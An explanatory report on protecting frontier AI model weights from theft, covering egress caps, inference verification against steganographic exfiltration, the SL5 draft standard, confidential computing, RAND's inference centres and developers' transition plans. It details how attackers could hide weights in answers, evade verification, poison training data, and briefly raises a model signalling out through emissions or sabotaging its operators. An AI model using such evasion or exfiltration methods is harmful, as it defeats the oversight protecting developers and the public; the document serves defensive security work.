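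The alarm should go off well below the cap. One megabit per second allows 10.8 GB a day. If a cluster normally sends 5 GB a day and nobody reacts until traffic hits the cap, a thief can send 5.8 GB a day unnoticed and needs about 172 days for the 1 TB file. If the alarm sounds at 6 GB, the thief can send only 1 GB a day and needs 1,000 days. In the discussion of *Text compression can help secure model weights*, the author agreed with a commenter that the amount an attacker can send without being caught depends on buffers like this gap between normal traffic and the alarm threshold. A threshold close to normal traffic causes more false alarms, and a team that gets one every time a researcher exports a large dataset will start ignoring them. An attempt to raise the cap should always trigger an alert, however little data is moving.

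### Anthropic's controls since May 2025

Anthropic introduced a cap in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 is a tier of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published frontier safety policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous model capabilities. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, many of which are common at other companies. It describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as more specific to protecting weights. These limit the rate at which data leaves the environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expects to lower the limits until even a thief who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected.

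To set the cap, Anthropic also had to work out what data was leaving its internal systems and why, which it says improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Other developers could get this benefit early, while their caps are still too high to stop an attacker. Anthropic's longer report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), calls the cap experimental and describes it as a step towards air-gapped networks, which the company may eventually need. The cap is therefore a first step in the sense used earlier, and it prepares for a long-lead control.

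According to the same report, Anthropic was still reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls. It put state attackers and sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3, meaning by the second group people who have standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request access. Anthropic did not publish in either account the outbound rate it allows, so outsiders cannot use it in the formula.

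The company also depends on other firms' data centres. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critic's post, argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. The argument is inferred from Anthropic's published commitments, not from any known breach. If a cloud provider's staff can change the network settings, they can lift the cap on outbound traffic, and so can anyone who takes over their accounts.

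### Research clusters and serving clusters

Outbound caps suit research clusters because researchers need to send little data out of them. A cap of 10.8 GB a day gives each of 50 researchers 216 MB, which is plenty for text, logs and charts. Remote-desktop video for all 50 at once would exceed the cap, so they would have to use tools that send less data.

If a serving cluster sends customers 100 billion tokens a day at about four bytes each, its output is 0.4 TB a day, which adds up to the size of the 1 TB weights file in 2.5 days. The average rate is 37 megabits per second, and the cap has to be higher than that to handle busy hours. An attacker who could send the weights in place of ordinary answers would finish within days without reaching the cap.

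Greenblatt's post assumes that a company's normal outbound traffic is comparable in size to its most capable model. This holds in the example, but a service with ten times the traffic would send out data equal in size to the weights every six hours. Images, voice and video increase the traffic further because they take up far more space than text. A bigger model helps, and so does splitting the service, with a tight cap on the cluster that runs the most capable model and a looser one elsewhere.

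The developer can also compress legitimate traffic and lower the cap to match. Rinberg and colleagues note that an ordinary compression program shrinks most text to about a third of its size, while methods that use a language model to predict the text reach about a tenth. Compressing to a tenth would extend the 2.5 days needed to steal the weights to 25. This takes extra computing on both sides of the boundary, and the sender and receiver must reproduce each other's calculations exactly, because a small numerical mismatch can garble everything after it. If the thief makes the weights 16 times smaller, the 25 days fall to about a day and a half, compared with under four hours if the developer had not compressed the text.

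Rinberg and colleagues also tested a method that cuts outbound traffic much further. A small model drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it, a large model answers them, and the small model revises its draft, so only ten bits leave the large model. Among problems that the small model had failed and a stronger model could solve, it then solved 23 to 72% of the easier ones and 7 to 38% of the harder ones. Much of the gain came from the questions themselves. On a set of programming problems, the small model recovered 38% with the large model's help and 36% when it answered its own questions. The large model was also given the correct answers, which no real service could supply. The method is far from replacing ordinary answers for customers.

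### Checking that the answers are genuine

A serving cluster must let a lot of text out, so its security depends partly on how much data a thief can hide in that text. An attacker who controls the server could choose the words of its answers to encode pieces of the weights, and an accomplice posing as a customer could collect them. Hiding data in ordinary-looking content is called steganography.

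*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposed flagging text to which a language model assigns low probability. This catches weights sent as strings of numbers, but a careful attacker can hide them in text that reads naturally. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tried a stricter test in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (November 2025), checking whether the model would have produced the text.

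The test relies on reproducing a model's output. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random. The randomness comes from a number called a seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should get nearly the same answer. Small rounding differences between machines prevent a perfect match, but in the experiments they left the next token in doubt only about 2% of the time.

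The design has three stages:

1. The server that handles customers' requests logs every prompt and answer, with the seed and the exact version of the model.
2. An isolated verification server re-runs a random sample with a trusted copy of the model and scores how plausible each token was, given the seed.
3. The security team reviews large discrepancies.

The checker already has the full answer, so it can score every token in one pass, which is several times faster than writing the answer. It can also check only a small sample of messages. If 1% of messages are malicious, checking 460 at random gives a 99% chance of including at least one malicious message, and checking about 12,500 gives the same chance of including at least 100.

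Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts from real conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. They counted the tokens that the checker would have accepted at each position and calculated the most information an attacker could convey by choosing among them, but they did not test an actual attack. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, this limit was under 0.5% of what unchecked text could carry, which would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200. They estimate that stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

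The false-alarm rate is harder to judge. The paper reports it as below 1% in the abstract and as 0.01% in the list of contributions. If each token carries an independent 0.01% risk, about 5% of honest 500-token answers contain a false alarm, and at 1% nearly all of them do. The experiment covered at most 250,000 tokens per model, so the lower rate amounts to at most about 25 flagged tokens per model. At either rate, a company cannot act on single tokens and has to pool the scores by customer, by machine or over time. Rinberg and colleagues leave the choice of method to the security team.

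*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) converts the 0.5% into about 0.1 bits per token. The example cluster produces 100 billion tokens a day, so a thief who controlled every answer could take at most 1.25 GB a day. Stealing the 1 TB file would take at least 800 days, and a file a tenth that size would take at least 80. The same paper argues that developers could push the leak towards zero by making the calculations exactly repeatable. However, *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that an attacker can reduce the 200-fold slowdown to about 100-fold, which halves both times.

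*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses the false alarms with a method that lets a company check the evidence after every response while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a level set in advance. Across four models, the method quickly caught attackers who did not know the seed. Some attackers who knew the seed went undetected for 250 responses by sending only a few hundredths of a bit per token. That rate is too slow to steal a large weights file, but according to the paper, the method would not stop the theft of small secrets.

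All of this works only if the logs are complete and the attacker can't predict which answers the checker will sample or influence the seeds. The verification server also needs its own copy of the weights, which the developer must protect too. Because that server only has to send out verdicts, the developer can cap its outbound traffic much more tightly than the serving cluster's.

Verification detects a theft in progress but does not stop it by itself. Rinberg and colleagues suggest several responses, such as slowing down suspicious accounts, isolating the machines that produced the flagged text, or withholding and regenerating answers that fail the check. They expect the cap and the checks to lengthen a theft from days to months or years, by which time the stolen model may have lost much of its value.

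### What a cap leaves open

Like a block on outbound connections, a cap covers only the network, so it does not stop someone from carrying out a hard drive. It also does not protect copies outside the boundary, such as those on customers' premises or in a forgotten backup.

If an attacker takes over the equipment that enforces the cap, or the account of someone who can change it, the cap no longer protects the weights. Instead of removing the cap, he could add his own destination to the list of approved large transfers, which might look like routine maintenance. The developer should therefore also measure the traffic on separate equipment, run by different administrators, and compare the two counts.

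Any practical cap still lets small files through, including passwords, source code, descriptions of training methods and encryption keys. Encryption keys are the most dangerous for the weights. If an encrypted backup of the weights sits on a less protected system, a thief can copy it from there at full speed and needs only a few hundred bits from inside the enclave to decrypt it.

A cap also does not stop someone from using the model without taking its weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors who reached Mythos Preview in April 2026 had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They had access for about two weeks, and nobody took the weights. The answers they received were ordinary traffic. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

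*Text compression can help secure model weights* describes a more speculative case in which a cap would still help after physical security had failed. If a state seized a data centre, its agents could have full control of the machines and still have to send the weights out through a narrow connection, which would give the owner time to recover the site. This would require hardware that destroys itself when opened, because otherwise the agents could remove the disks.

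## Controls that take years to build

Developers can't buy self-destructing machines at short notice, because engineers have to design the self-destruct mechanism into the hardware. Shielding buildings and thoroughly vetting staff also take much longer than the 6 to 12 months RAND allows for its SL3 controls.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the most detailed plan for these controls. It is a first draft (version 0.1) from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025. The group's technical members are about 100 specialists from AI developers, government and data-centre companies. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, which does not imply that they endorse the draft. The draft covers only the measures that developers must plan years ahead. It builds on the same NIST catalogue as RAND's SL3 controls and lists what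 SL5 adds.

The task force plans against RAND's OC5 attacker, a top-priority state operation with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. Its main example of a target is a company close to automating AI research. At that stage, the task force argues, more of a model's economic value comes from speeding up the company's own research and less from serving customers. The design depends on this assumption, because a developer that uses its best model mainly in-house can do without a public connection. The task force also wants to protect research software, the data that goes into models and the answers that come out. It aims to prevent sabotage as well as keep secrets, because an attacker might prefer to sabotage a model.

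### An isolated network with weight enclaves

Everything that handles a protected model sits on the SL5 Network, which has no outside connection. The network can cover several sites, including an office in San Francisco, if every site meets the same building rules. Encrypted links join the sites, and each passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw or backdoor in one device doesn't expose the traffic.

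The weight enclaves are further isolated within this network. Training, fine-tuning, interpretability research and running the model all take place inside them. Only code that has been tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and the task force bans interactive coding there. If testing and signing took a day, a researcher who now tries 20 small changes in an afternoon would have to plan them all in advance or spend a month on them. Experiments that AI models write and run don't need to read the weights, so they run in confined environments on the wider network without a full human review of the code.

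The requirement that each enclave fit in a single facility has the largest effect on research. No network may directly connect two enclaves, and data too large for the egress cap must be moved on encrypted disks.

Developers that split a training run between sites synchronize the sites by exchanging gradients, the corrections that training calculates for each weight. For the trillion-weight model in the earlier example, one full set of gradients at one byte each is 1 TB, which would take 93 days to send under a cap of 1 megabit per second. The task force speculatively suggests having couriers carry the gradients between sites once a day instead. If one training step takes 30 seconds, each site would run 2,880 steps between deliveries. The task force accepts that distributed training may be infeasible under this rule.

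If a company can't distribute training across sites, its largest site limits the size of the models it can train. *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports estimated power draws of 751 megawatts for Anthropic and Amazon's Project Rainier site in Indiana and about 295 megawatts for OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site in Texas. A developer that had planned to train across three 300-megawatt sites would lose two-thirds of its computing power for any single run if it were confined to one. It would need to plan for this early, because companies choose sites and arrange electricity years before the machines arrive.

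### Shielded buildings

The task force takes most of its building rules from ICD 705, the directive that American intelligence agencies follow when they build rooms for their most sensitive secrets. Every machine on the SL5 Network, and every desk with access to it, must be in a "Red Zone". The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier, and people enter through two interlocking doors that prevent anyone from following them in. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them. Alarms must get a response within five minutes where sensitive material is left in the open, or within 15 minutes where staff lock it away.

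Much of the expense comes from shielding. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals and its power use changes as it works, and a skilled eavesdropper can recover information from both. The task force wants shielding around the whole zone and again around the racks that process protected models. The rack shielding is specified to reduce signals by 100 decibels, which lets through one ten-billionth of their power. The inner layer also addresses a more speculative risk, that an advanced model might learn to vary its machine's emissions to send messages out.

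A developer cannot easily add this kind of barrier to a finished data centre, because the builder has to treat every hole that a power cable or cooling pipe makes in the shield. There would be many pipes, since racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, according to Help Net Security. Refitting a working hall would probably mean switching it off for months. The developer also has to decide which threats to defend against before design begins, because different rules apply depending on whether it wants to stop only theft or also sabotage and misbehaving models.

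Red Zones prohibit phones, wireless devices, cameras and video calls, and researchers cannot work on the protected network from home. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the strongest protection of research know-how to have similar effects on remote work, travel and communication.

The draft also lets a company's own chief security officer accredit its buildings. The task force lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. An officer who fails a new building would be rejecting something the company has already paid for, which is a reason to want an outside inspector.

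### Graduated staff vetting

Each job gets one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access (SenL-1) to custody of the weights (SenL-5). Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US government security clearances. At the top two levels, investigators also interview employees and their references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months for SenL-1 staff and every 13 months for SenL-5 staff.

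Staff at higher levels have more duties. SenL-3 staff report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, SenL-4 staff also give notice of travel, and custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Any operation on the weights requires two people, including at least one custodian.

Two authorised people must always be present in a Red Zone, and anyone without SenL-5, including SenL-4 staff and repair technicians, must be escorted by a SenL-5 holder throughout. Because all access to the protected network is from Red Zones, this rule could be very expensive. If 300 researchers at lower levels worked there and one escort could watch ten of them, the company would need 30 SenL-5 holders on duty as escorts. It could clear the researchers to SenL-5 instead, but then hundreds of people would hold a status meant for a few custodians. A separate framework document covers edge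 cases, and the task force may yet soften the rule, but a company planning to adopt the current draft should first work out how many escorts it would need.

Vetting takes time because investigators have to find and interview people, so a company that starts only when it needs the protection will have staff waiting to be vetted. The draft permits provisional access during vetting if other controls compensate. This helps with a few late hires, but if most of the staff have provisional access, the company is relying mainly on the other controls.

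A company can't investigate people as deeply as a government can, because the law limits which sources private employers may consult. The task force hasn't settled how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring the privacy laws of California and Illinois allow.

### Checks on suppliers and data

An attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other control. The task force therefore wants developers to rank their suppliers by importance, hold subcontractors to the same terms, buy from several makers where the market allows, and inspect critical parts with tests such as X-ray and electrical testing. It also wants them to test a sample of accelerators (the chips that do a model's arithmetic) before accepting a delivery.

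Sampling works well for finding a fault that every chip shares, but it is much less effective at finding a few altered chips. If an attacker has tampered with 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 and the developer tests 300, the sample has about a 26% chance of including any of them. Even if a tampered chip is sampled, a good backdoor might pass the test.

Government help would make some of this easier. The Trusted Foundry programme, for example, serves private companies only if they are working on government contracts. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, recommends that the US Commerce Department map the supply chains for AI data centre components and discourage developers from buying them from China.

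Developers need these checks in place before they buy the hardware. If they add the checks later, a compromised chip may already have processed the weights, and the only remedy is to take working machines apart.

The task force treats outside data like hardware, because data can also carry an attack. Someone could plant text in a training set to give the model a hidden weakness, or hide instructions in a document that a model will read. All outside data, including text, images, audio, code and configuration files, must wait in a physically separate staging area until it passes automatic screening, and people review what the screening flags. Researchers therefore have to wait for new datasets and software packages.

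Help Net Security cites research that found that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of bad samples, however large the training set. This makes screening difficult. Suppose 500 poisoned documents are enough, the training set has a billion documents, and the detector catches 95% of the poisoned ones while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. An attacker who plants 10,000 documents still gets 500 through, and reviewers have a million harmless documents to read. The task force concedes that the best available defences are insufficient against a sophisticated attacker. It asks developers to record which version of the detector screened which data, so they can scan the data again when better tools exist. If a new scan reveals that a model has learned from poisoned data, the developer may have to retrain the model.

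### Chips that protect the weights from their own computer

An accelerator sits inside an ordinary computer, called the host, whose main processor runs the operating system and sends the accelerator its work. An attacker who controls the host can normally read the accelerator's memory, including the weights. SL5 accelerators would have to prevent this. The weights arrive encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host's access to part of its memory, then decrypts the weights there and does the calculation. It encrypts the results before restoring the host's access. The accelerator also encrypts whatever it sends to other accelerators and runs only signed code.

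Confidential computing is the commercial technology closest to this. The hardware creates a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's owner cannot look into. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two uses for it in a joint paper: hiding customers' data from whoever runs the model, and hiding the model itself. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) explains that the model works on unencrypted data and weights inside the environment, while outsiders see neither.

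Someone still has to decide which machines may have the weights, and attestation supplies the evidence. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip, which the chip never reveals.
2. As the machine starts, the hardware takes a digital fingerprint of the software that it loads.
3. A separate server, which holds the key that decrypts the weights, sends the machine a random number. This prevents the machine from reusing an old answer.
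4. The chip signs the random number and the fingerprints.
5. The server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprints with its list of approved software.
6. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only this machine can open.

Attestation proves what software is running and on which chip, but a machine still passes the check if its approved software has a flaw.

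Current chips fall short of the draft in several ways. On Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the accelerator relies on the protected environment of the host's main processor to isolate its memory and verify code, so an attacker who breaks that environment can undermine both. Commercial products also leave physical attacks out of their threat models, even though a state that can get an agent into the building will consider them.

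Approved operations that are harmless alone could also leak the weights when run in a certain order. For example, one might copy a block of numbers to a scratch area, and another might then return the scratch area to the host. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, addresses this by having the chip's firmware check that operations run in an approved sequence. Under this design, the owner also does not need to trust the main processor.

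Memory is a further weakness. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that Nvidia's confidential computing controls who may read an accelerator's main memory but does not encrypt its contents. Encrypting them would slow every calculation too much. The weights are therefore unencrypted both in that memory and in the processing cores, and someone with a hardware probe or a way around the firmware could still read them. The paper puts the added delay of confidential computing at about 10 to 20% and says that most models run without it.

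Nvidia makes the stronger claim that, in its design for models that run on a customer's own premises, the developer "retains exclusive control of model weights and source code". This is a vendor's claim, and it is hardest to fulfil on the customer's premises, because the customer has physical access to the machine and the threat model excludes physical attacks. Nvidia also advertises encryption across whole racks of its next-generation Rubin hardware, according to VentureBeat. That would meet the task force's demand for encryption between accelerators, but would not by itself meet the demand for protection from physical tampering.

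VentureBeat reports a survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, in which 75% of organisations were adopting confidential computing. However, only 18% had it in production, while 57% were running pilots.

Chip designers must include security features before tapeout, the point at which the design goes to the factory. A developer that finds a feature missing when the chips arrive has to wait for a later generation. The task force therefore tells developers to approach chipmakers while a product is still being designed and to write the features into the purchase contract. It lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will exist in time.

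A more ambitious proposal is the secure weight module, a tamper-resistant hardware unit that would guard the weights against theft or misuse. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere to rank the field's priorities. Confidential computing came fourth in importance and the secure weight module eighth. The closest existing device is the hardware security module, which banks use to store encryption keys. A key is tiny, and the device can use it without releasing it. A model's weights, however, run to terabytes, and the accelerators need them for every word the model produces. The secure weight module would have to contain the accelerators or feed them at very high speed over a protected link, so it is a research project rather than a product developers can buy.

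Employees of Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, helped compile the ranking. They disclose this affiliation, which gives readers more reason to doubt the paper's advice on testing than its advice on hardware.

### What software can do in the meantime

A developer can already encrypt its weights and release the key only to machines that pass attestation. OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, has published a draft standard for doing this when weights leave the developer's own servers, called the Weight Custody Manifest. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the developer signs a list of conditions, and a key server checks each machine against the list at launch. The developer can withdraw access later, but this can't recover weights already decrypted and copied.

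OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 accelerator and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. Outsiders can't confirm that from the public test suite, because its 91 tests use synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic check of the accelerator. They test the program's logic but not the hardware. No amount of testing would stop an attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key from producing the same valid signature as a genuine machine. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on confidential-computing chips, and OPAQUE acknowledges them.

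Releasing keys this way is a first step in the sense used earlier, because the developer builds the key server and the list of approved software once and can keep using them when better chips arrive.

Software can also make stolen memory harder to use. Programs that run AI models usually store the weights in long continuous blocks and read them in a predictable order, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out the model's structure. Jain and colleagues cite one attack that reconstructed a neural network perfectly by monitoring the connection between host and accelerator, and another that copied an accelerator's memory during idle moments without interrupting its work.

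The CloakLM software breaks up patterns in how model weights are stored and moved. It limits how fast data can move between host and accelerator, shuffles the order of the weights within and between layers, and scatters them across physical memory. The legitimate program keeps a map of where everything is, so a thief without the map gets only fragments. In the developers' tests on Llama and Qwen models, the program ran almost as fast as before.

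Jain and colleagues describe the aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". The weights are still there, unencrypted, so a state with a thousand specialists could try to put the fragments back in order. The method also fails completely against an attacker who controls the host's operating system or can read the map. It therefore suits a developer that rents accelerators in someone else's data centre and worries about neighbouring customers or a technician with a probe. It is probably a stopgap, since a developer has little reason to shuffle memory once the hardware protects it.

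A third option, which needs no new chips, is for developers to fuse many small operations into a few large programs, verify that none of them leaks the weights, alone or in combination, and allow only those programs to run. The task force considers this promising but warns that it may be more complicated to implement. It suits a service that runs the same model continuously much better than a research group that often invents new operations.

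### Ready by 2028 or 2029

The task force wants frontier developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It does not ask them to operate at that level from then on. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosted the project, gave the interval as three to six months.

A developer can move weights, close connections, restrict code and transfer staff to new offices within six months. Putting up a shielded building or designing a chip takes longer, so those have to exist before the developer decides to switch, and it pays for them even if it never does. If it expects a dangerous model in January, it must decide by the previous July to protect the model from the first day.

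By its own account, the SL5 Task Force may be late. The Institute for Security and Technology thought that, on the default path, developers would probably automate AI research before anyone reached SL5. The task force is building a prototype data centre with frontier developers, and its recruitment page, MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, says the technology is needed within one to two years. The task force also plans to measure how much an air gap slows researchers down, which is now largely guesswork.

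Three open questions could change the plan itself:

- Private vetting may not be good enough. The remedies are classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers, and a company can't obtain any of them alone.
- Nobody knows whether software can reliably detect adversarial data. The task force asks for investment in research, but it cannot schedule a breakthrough for 2028.
- Long-distance links may be impossible to secure against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If so, the ban on connecting enclaves stands and training stays on one site. If someone shows that the links are safe, the task force says it may change the requirement.

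Developers need the answer on long-distance links soonest, because they are choosing sites now. A cautious company would plan one large site with room to expand, which would be useful whatever the answer.

Government standards bodies are paying attention but have made less progress. The programme of a workshop that NIST (2026) held in July included Lisa Thiergart, who leads the task force, and a RAND talk on SL3. That month, NIST also released the first public draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which reviews the threats to AI data centres and offers basic recommendations.

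### RAND's secure inference data centres

In August 2026, RAND published a design for a site that would only run finished models, not train them. Its researchers say developers can build such a site today with proven technologies, whereas in 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach with existing means. Most of the difference probably comes from what the new design leaves out.

The designers start by dividing the site into separate parts, so that an attacker who breaks into one doesn't gain access to the others. They allow data to cross between parts only under strict rules. Data diodes make a connection one-way, because each has only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The sender never gets confirmation that a message arrived, so it has to repeat messages or add redundant data in case some is lost.

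A site that answers questions must let questions in and answers out. Two diodes pointing in opposite directions still allow that round trip, and a thief could try to hide pieces of the weights in the answers. The advantage of the diodes is that engineers have only two simple paths to inspect and can put an egress cap on the outward one.

The rules for crossing between parts also go through formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design has a stated property for every possible input. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Proofs become much harder as a system grows, so the design keeps each component to the minimum of features, from the overall concept down to the circuits. A proof can show that a circuit never sends data the wrong way, but it has to assume that the factory made the circuit correctly and that nobody bribed the installer.

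RAND accepts heavy restrictions in return, including limited connectivity, fixed software and few people allowed inside. It recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. A customer who expects a new model every few weeks would find the service frustrating.

Comer, who works at RAND, and Young made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), a study of how to protect an AI data centre from a hostile state. They listed the steps the site has to perform, cut every step and feature it could do without, and wrote rules for what remained. Their site tolerates delays, runs fixed software without networking, restricts what comes in and keeps almost nobody on the premises. They conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited potential, which is the strongest argument here against hardening an existing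 one.

| | *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | RAND's inference data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training, research and internal use | Running finished models |
| Software | New code allowed after testing and signing | Fixed |
| Connections | None outside; encrypted links between company sites | Limited, through one-way diodes |
| Main obstacle | Missing chip features, unsolved detection of adversarial data, limits of private vetting | Restrictions that few users will accept |
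| Readiness | 2028 or 2029, then up to six months to switch on | Buildable now, according to RAND |

RAND's design is "buildable now" in the sense that its parts exist, but they still have to be assembled and tested by skilled attackers trying to break in. RAND recommends that interested organisations begin detailed design and prototyping. The task force's design requires more work, including the development of chips that nobody sells. Fixed software also makes the host computer harder to take over, so the gaps in current accelerators probably matter less in RAND's design.

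A finished model comes from a training site, though, and a copy left there or in its backups would undo the protection. A developer that builds an inference centre first would have to either delete every other copy of that model and give up further training on it, or guard the training cluster just as well. Guarding the cluster that well would require the buildings, chips and staff in the task force's draft.

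## Writing the transition plan: triggers, deadlines and what to do before controls are ready

A shielded building takes years to construct, so a developer may finish training a dangerous model before the protection it needs is in place. A transition plan settles beforehand what the company will do if that happens. It ties each level of protection to a capability and names the person who declares that a model has reached it. It also sets a deadline for each control and a response in case a model reaches the capability before the control is ready. A company that waits until the model is finished to decide these things will be deciding them under pressure to launch.

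### Tying protection to capabilities

Developers usually tie protection to what a model can do, since a thief gains more from a more capable model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, lists four capability thresholds, three of which call for protection against theft:

- The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons.
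- The model can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- The model can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, which Anthropic for now tests only in AI research.

The remaining threshold concerns AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them.

The research threshold is hard to define precisely. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If compute and algorithms each improve 3-fold in a normal year, effective scale grows 9-fold, so a doubled year would need growth of about 81-fold.

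In July, Anthropic added that steady overall progress does not count, even if AI tools are making up for a slowdown elsewhere. That may be sensible for forecasting runaway progress, but it is less useful for deciding how well to guard the weights, because a thief gets the model's research ability whether or not the industry as a whole is speeding up. A developer could therefore use a lower trigger for security, such as the share of its research that the model can do unaided.

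The trigger must also allow for the time between tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests every three months and a safety buffer, so that a model would still be safe after a sixfold increase in effective compute. The 2024 version lengthened the interval to six months, or a fourfold increase in effective compute, and dropped the fixed buffer because there was too little scientific basis for a precise figure. With six months between tests, a model could be over the threshold for months before anyone checks. A cautious plan would start the security work at a warning level below the threshold, when testers can no longer rule out that the next model will cross it.

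### Who decides, and by when

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks competitors are already creating, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the company's directors, must also approve it.

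Letting a developer's executives decide when a trigger has been met gives the decision to people who know the systems, but the chief executive is also responsible for revenue, which creates a conflict of interest. One remedy is to let the head of security make that decision and allow only the board to overrule them. Another is outside inspection. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that Anthropic's chief executive wants external auditors to use simulated cyberattacks to test how well developers protect their weights.

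The deadline follows from the lead time:

latest start = earliest plausible arrival of the model − time needed to build the control

Suppose a control takes nine months to implement, and the company estimates a 10% chance that the model arrives by March 2028 and a 50% chance that it arrives by September 2028. If work starts in December 2027, there is a 50% chance that the model arrives before the control is ready. Starting in June 2027 reduces that chance to 10%. The extra six months may prove unnecessary, but starting early usually costs less than delaying a finished model.

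### If the model arrives first

The company can stop the work, restrict it, or carry on and disclose the risk.

Stopping a training run prevents the company from creating more capable weights, but the versions it has already saved still need protection. Engineers should encrypt them and move them to disks with no network connection. Stopping is expensive because staff and chips sit idle, so the company needs to know what would let it resume.

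Restricting internal use keeps some of the benefit. The company might run the model on one cluster for a few dozen people, with no customer access and no copies elsewhere. This reduces the number of accounts an attacker can steal and the number of machines to watch, but the weights still exist and can be stolen.

If a company carries on before its controls are ready and discloses this, customers, investors and governments can react, and embarrassment may push the company to work faster. Disclosure does not stop a thief, though, and too much detail would help attackers, so companies withhold some of it. Anthropic presents its case in risk reports every three to six months, such as the August *Risk Report* (2026), and must say publicly where it has redacted them.

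A plan can combine these responses. Restriction is a sensible default, with a full stop if the restricted cluster fails a security test. If the company instead continues and discloses the gap, it should do so only for a fixed period that the board has approved, because otherwise disclosure becomes a substitute for the control.

### Three developers' policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both predate the current generation of models. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, much of which dates back to 2023. Google published three versions of its framework between May 2024 and September 2025, so planners should check for newer editions of both before relying on the details.

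| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Help with chemical or biological weapons; automated research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research |
| Weight security | At least ASL-3. For new weapons and automated research, about RAND SL4, as a recommendation to the industry | Security controls for High, stricter ones for Critical | Recommended: about RAND SL2 for most levels, SL3 for accelerated AI research, SL4 for automated AI research |
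| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and trust | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee oversees | Google's internal governance bodies |
| Deadline | No date for SL4; dated goals in a separate roadmap | Before release for High; during development for Critical | No date; a response plan once tests reach an early-warning level |
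| If the model arrives first | Must delay only if clearly ahead, or if all close rivals are safe; otherwise may go ahead and publish its reasoning | Hold the release; at Critical, halt development until suitable standards exist | May put release or development on hold |
| Allowance for rivals | Separates its own plans from advice to the industry | May relax requirements if a rival releases a risky model without similar safeguards | May depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures |

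On paper, OpenAI has the firmest rule for a model that is ready before its security controls are, because a Critical rating affects development as well as release. Google's policy is the easiest to plan from because it matches specific capabilities to RAND security levels. Anthropic publishes the most about its schedule but promises less about the level of security it will reach.

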